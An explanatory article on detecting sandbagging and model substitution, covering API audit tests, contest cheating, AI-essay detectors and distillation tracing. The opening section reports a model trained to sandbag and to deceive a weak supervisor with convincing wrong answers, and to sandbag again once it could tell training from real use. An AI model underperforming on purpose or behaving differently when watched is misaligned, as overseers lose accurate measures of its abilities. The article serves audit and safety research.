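Sandbagging is harder to remove when evaluators have no good demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied this with a model trained to sandbag in mathematics, science and programming. The figures here come from a report by The Decoder, an AI news site. Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered 83–99% of the model's full performance. Without verified answers, the researchers used weaker models as supervisors, and fine-tuning on demonstrations from the weakest one recovered only 40% in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone almost always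 failed, because the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor.

The two methods worked much better in sequence. Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations made the model try correct answers again, which reinforcement learning could then reward. Together they recovered 88–99% of full performance, even with the weakest supervisor.

These results held only when the model could not tell training from real use. When it could, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Some models answered correctly during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards, so evaluators need to measure the recovered skill in conditions the model cannot tell from real use.

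## Telling whether another, stronger model produced the output

A model's score can also overstate its skill if a stronger model supplied the answers. An investigator can argue that this happened by showing that the work is too good for its supposed author, or that it has features typical of a particular other author.

Tests for cheating in chess mostly measure whether a player's moves are better than their rating predicts. A high z-score shows that they are, but it reveals little about which engine helped, since strong engines choose the same move in most positions. Chess sites get some evidence of which engine it was when they also check whether the moves match one engine's typical choices.

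Most audits of AI models try to identify the author by comparing the outputs with those of a known model. This comparison works the same way whether the true author is stronger, weaker or equally good. To show that a stronger model wrote something, an investigator also needs to measure that model's skill separately.

### Comparing a service with the model it advertises

Many identity tests address model substitution. Customers usually reach a language model through a company's servers and see only its text output, so the company could save money by substituting a cheaper model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely.

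Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a way to detect it. The auditor must hold a genuine copy of the advertised model and know its settings, so the test works only for models with public weights. It has five steps:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each, and limits the replies to 30 tokens (words or parts of words).
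2. The local copy writes 100 replies to each prompt.
3. The local copy scores every reply. At each point in the text, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens, so a reply made up entirely of the likeliest tokens scores 0.
4. For each prompt, the auditor finds the place of the service's reply among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30. A random number breaks ties.
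5. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the advertised model, its reply is simply one more draw from the distribution that produced the local replies, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. If another model wrote the replies, they may contain too many unexpected tokens, and the ranks will pile up near 1. The test measures the departure from an even spread with

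ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

where n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give 0.02, while ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. In a large audit of an honest service, the total exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether a reply is any good.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced different shares of the service's replies, from 0 to 100%, and averaged the test's power over those shares.

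| What produced the replaced replies | Average power |
|---|---|
| The same model with a hidden prompt meant to disable its safeguards | 0.86–0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit copy | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit copy | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit copy | 0.05 |

An average power of 0.05 is no better than chance. To interpret the higher averages, suppose that power stayed at the 5% false-positive rate up to some share of replies, then jumped to 100%. The jump would come at about 12% of replies for an average of 0.89, and at about 64% for an average of 0.39.

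The test most easily detected a change that only added an instruction and left the model's weights alone. It did not detect the 8-bit copy, even though the copy's weights were different. The test therefore detects changed behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of a different model.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider that substitutes another model's answer one time in ten is much like a chess player who consults an engine on a few moves per game. How much evidence an auditor needs depends on whether they can recognise a single substituted answer.

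*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tries to make single answers recognisable. Its method, IRIS, has a model produce random digits or coin tosses, because language models are bad at this and each has its own favourite sequences. A classifier learns which replies are rare for the advertised model but common for a substitute. If the advertised model almost never gives such replies, the number of queries needed is about

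m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where ε is the substituted share, q is the chance that a substituted reply is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. With ε at 10%, q at 50% and δ at 5%, m is about 60. Halving the share only doubles the number of queries. In tests on commercial models, the typical number needed to distinguish a diluted service from an honest one 95% of the time was 8 queries at a 40% share, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. Some pairs of leading models were much harder, and shares of 5–10% remained undetectable even after 256 queries.

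If the substituted answers only shift an average, halving their share quadruples the evidence needed. Chess match rates behave this way because honest players often find the engine's move themselves. Under the assumptions used earlier, a player who gets help on two moves per game reaches an average z of 5 after about 105 games, and a player who gets help on one move per game does so after about 420. Unlike a chess official, an auditor of a language model can also choose the questions and repeat them easily. Each reply contains many tokens, whereas a chess move is a single decision.

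Honest providers complicate the comparison by running the same model at different temperatures (a setting for how random the replies are), discouraging repetition to different degrees, or adding their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for this. It measures how unlikely each reply is under the advertised model, finds the one temperature that best explains the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely. The auditor sets the threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. A change of settings tends to shift all the replies together, while a substitute model adds a few that remain unlikely at any temperature.

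These are the chances of detecting substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 short replies:

| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

A substitute model is harder to detect when it is more closely related to the original. When the previous release ran on its developer's own platform and gave longer replies, the power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a 25% share. The rank-based test did worse. After Mei and colleagues raised its threshold to allow for the same honest variation, it had no power to detect a 10% share of either of the two main substitutes they tried.

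### Flags without a substitution

An auditor who finds a difference still has to explain it. The IRIS study measured how often its test flagged a service after different changes, with 80 replies per audit:

| Change to the service | Flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, very different temperature | 30% |
| Same model, no randomness | 60% |
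| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different base model | 78% |

The flag is almost ten times as likely with a different model as with a slight temperature change, so it is good evidence of a different model if those are the only two possibilities. If the alternative is a change of reasoning effort, a flag multiplies the odds of a different model by only 78/61, or about 1.3. Effort can visibly change a model's habits. For example, gpt-oss-120b began its random digits with 274 in 41% of replies at minimal effort and in 8% at high effort.

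*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* doesn't count changes in effort as substitution, because customers can see them in the number of tokens they pay for. That is reasonable for a billing dispute, but someone who receives only the finished work can't see the token count. The size of the difference is more informative than whether the test flags one. IRIS estimated an average substituted share of 0.53 for a different model and 0.14 for a change in effort.

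Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary honest services, and their method flagged each in at most 6.9% of audits. But it flagged one provider, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. When they left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the false-positive rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27% on short replies. A baseline that omits ordinary variation makes an honest party look suspicious, as an outdated chess rating does.

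*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting when a service has substituted another model. The test repeatedly asks the service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compares its choices with those of a trusted service. An audit of 250 requests costs less than five cents, and it detected most of the complete substitutions among 16 models. However, Miao, Huang and colleagues state that the test cannot distinguish a substitute from the same model with a search tool or some other undisclosed addition.

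Naming the substitute is harder still, because the model that produced the output may not be among the candidates. IRIS identified the right model from a library of 45 in 85% of cases after eight queries, compared with 2% for guessing. When the researchers left some models out of the library, an omitted model looked less familiar than a listed one only 70% of the time. An investigator who always names the best match will therefore sometimes name a model that did not produce the output.

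### Equal scores, different errors

Identity tests can also use ordinary test questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stored many models' answers to their safety benchmarks, then collected new answers from 16 services on 500 questions each. They matched each service to the stored model whose results it agreed with most often. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two catalogue entries, but these agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with itself on a second run, which suggests that both names led to the same model.

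Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared all 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models. An ability test of 40 questions could distinguish 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had nearly equal abilities on every benchmark, yet they typically disagreed on 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. ("Ability" here includes traits such as strictness in refusing harmful requests.)

Some of this disagreement is noise, because a model does not always repeat its own results. If a model disagreed with itself on 25% of questions in TruthfulQA, the benchmark with the unstable grading, and on 2.8% in all the others, it would disagree with itself on roughly 320 questions across the whole set. The typical pair of equally able models disagrees on more than three times that many, so most such pairs differ by more than noise. The closest pair of any kind disagreed on only 284 questions, which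 noise alone could explain.

Two models can therefore have the same skill and fail on different questions, like two chess players with the same rating who miss different tactics. If a provider swapped one for the other, the score would barely change, so an estimate of ability would not reveal the swap, though the pattern of errors could. An unfamiliar pattern of errors, however, is not evidence that the new model is stronger. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that a match shows continuity of behaviour, not that the weights are the same, and that they did not test models trained to evade the comparison.

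### AI help in contests and essays

When investigators check people's work, they rely more on the person's ability, as in chess. Programming contests are the closest parallel, because contestants have Elo-like ratings, the problems differ in difficulty, and a computer checks the solutions. Contests have traditionally used software that looks for similar submissions. According to *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025), this software largely fails to catch AI-written code, which doesn't closely resemble other contestants' code or known sources. Human reviewers may notice an odd style, but a contestant can instruct the AI to write simply.

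*FAIR* (2025) used interviews with people involved in the contests to examine how the contest community responded. Volunteers had set up their own detection groups, one of which generated AI solutions in advance and looked for suspicious patterns, such as a contestant who solves the hardest problem but skips easier ones. This group's approach combines both kinds of argument, since the AI solutions are evidence of identity and the odd pattern is the kind that person-fit statistics measure.

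The volunteers' error rates are unknown. One interviewee said that having several coaches discuss each case, instead of accepting a single reviewer's judgment, brought false positives "very close to zero", but that is only an impression. *FAIR* also describes a false positive that reviewers had to re-examine. In another case, a volunteer system flagged an interviewee who had earlier denounced AI cheating, and a second review supported the finding with linked submissions and an analysis of patterns.

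Detectors of AI-written essays judge style, not quality, and they can be badly wrong. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a test of seven detectors on 91 essays. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, whose writers were not native English speakers. These figures match an experiment published in 2023, so newer detectors may do better. At that false-positive rate, even a detector that caught every AI-written essay would multiply the odds of AI use by only about 1.6 (1/0.61). If one student in five had used AI, a flag would raise the probability from 20% to 29%.

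Students also use AI to edit their own writing, which makes it unclear what a detector should report. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a lightly edited text can count either as AI writing or as assisted human writing, and warns against comparing the resulting rates as if they were ordinary errors. Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that American universities are turning away from AI detectors.

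Arguing that an essay is beyond a student's ability is not much easier, because most students have no precise rating and AI can now do many assignments well. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, cites research with staff and students from at least 127 institutions, which found that students could complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement. Goldbach recommends assessing how students develop and defend their work. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* likewise calls interviews the strongest defence. An interview measures what the person can do now, under supervision, which gives the investigator a better baseline than an old grade or rating.

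### Why surprisingly good work may be genuine

The same argument is weaker for AI models than for people, because a model's performance can change much faster. Suppose a model has solved 5% of a set of hard problems, and someone submits 12 correct solutions out of 20 under its name. If the model had an independent 5% chance of solving each problem, this would happen about once in 50 billion submissions. That rules out luck, but the result could still come from a better version of the model, more effort, or a legitimate tool.

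The simplest alternative explanation for unexpectedly strong output is that the agent itself has improved. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings for three old OpenAI models on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4o was rated 808, o1-preview 1258 and o1 1673. Under the Elo formula, o1 should score more than 99% against GPT-4o, so an investigator who knew only GPT-4o's rating would have judged o1's work impossible for an OpenAI model. The change from o1-preview to o1 came from further training. Investigators can make the same error, on a smaller scale, with junior chess players who improve faster than their ratings.

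Even an up-to-date rating may depend on the questions. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that o4-mini-high's Codeforces rating fell from above 2300 to about 1900 within a few contests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points, possibly because the organisers had begun to choose problems that AI handles badly, to discourage cheating. A baseline from such contests would be too low for ordinary problems, so a model's honest work on ordinary problems would look too good to be its own.

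More effort can have an equally large effect without any change to the model. If the model in the example can make 20 independent attempts at each problem and test which one works, its chance of solving a problem rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Twelve correct solutions out of 20 would then be slightly below average. Longer reasoning also helps, as it did when o4-mini played chess.

Tools make it harder to say who produced an output. QUEEN's strength at chess comes from its specialised network, and the rules determine whether that counts as the system's own skill or as outside help. The investigator therefore needs to know which tools the supposed author had and to measure the baseline with the same tools.

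Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", permanently transfers some of the teacher's skill. *Watermark Basins* (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, keeping only those with the right final answer. The student's scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose well above their original levels. After such training, the student can produce the better work without access to the teacher, so a score from before the training no longer indicates the limit of what it can do.

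To argue convincingly that an output is too good for the model that supposedly produced it, an investigator needs a recent baseline for the same version of that model, with the same effort and tools, on comparable questions. An investigator with access to the model can get this baseline by running it again under supervision. If the model repeatedly fails to produce work of that quality under the same conditions, outside help becomes more likely, unless the model is deliberately underperforming in the rerun.

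### Tracing a model's teacher

Distillation also makes a model's habits weaker evidence of which model wrote an output, because the student may pick up the teacher's habits along with its skill. The student can then write, on its own, an output that resembles the teacher's work and is better than anything it could have written before distillation. Distillation explains both the resemblance and the quality, so they should not count as independent evidence that the teacher supplied the answer.

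In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's outputs, given a limited list of candidates. The tasks included summarising, answering questions and following instructions. Shared words and phrases alone did not identify the teacher reliably. Grammatical patterns worked better, because students tended to reuse their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns.

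Deciding whether a model had a teacher at all is harder, since its habits could also come from its other training data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds the problem easier when the auditor has an earlier version of the same model. The auditor measures how much more strongly the new version favours each candidate teacher's outputs than the old version did, and picks the teacher with the most consistent increase. Like comparing a model with its earlier results to detect sandbagging, this method requires an earlier version that predates the behaviour in question. Several candidates can also leave similar traces if they learned from each other.

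A developer who wants to protect a model can prepare for this. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a stand-in for the unknown student to predict which word choices will leave the most detectable trace after training, and the teacher then favours those words. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger detection than earlier marking methods with little loss of quality, even when the student's design was unknown. *Watermark Basins* likewise found that students trained on marked solutions did about as well in mathematics as a student trained on unmarked ones. Such a trace is evidence that a model learned from the teacher, but not that the teacher wrote any particular answer.
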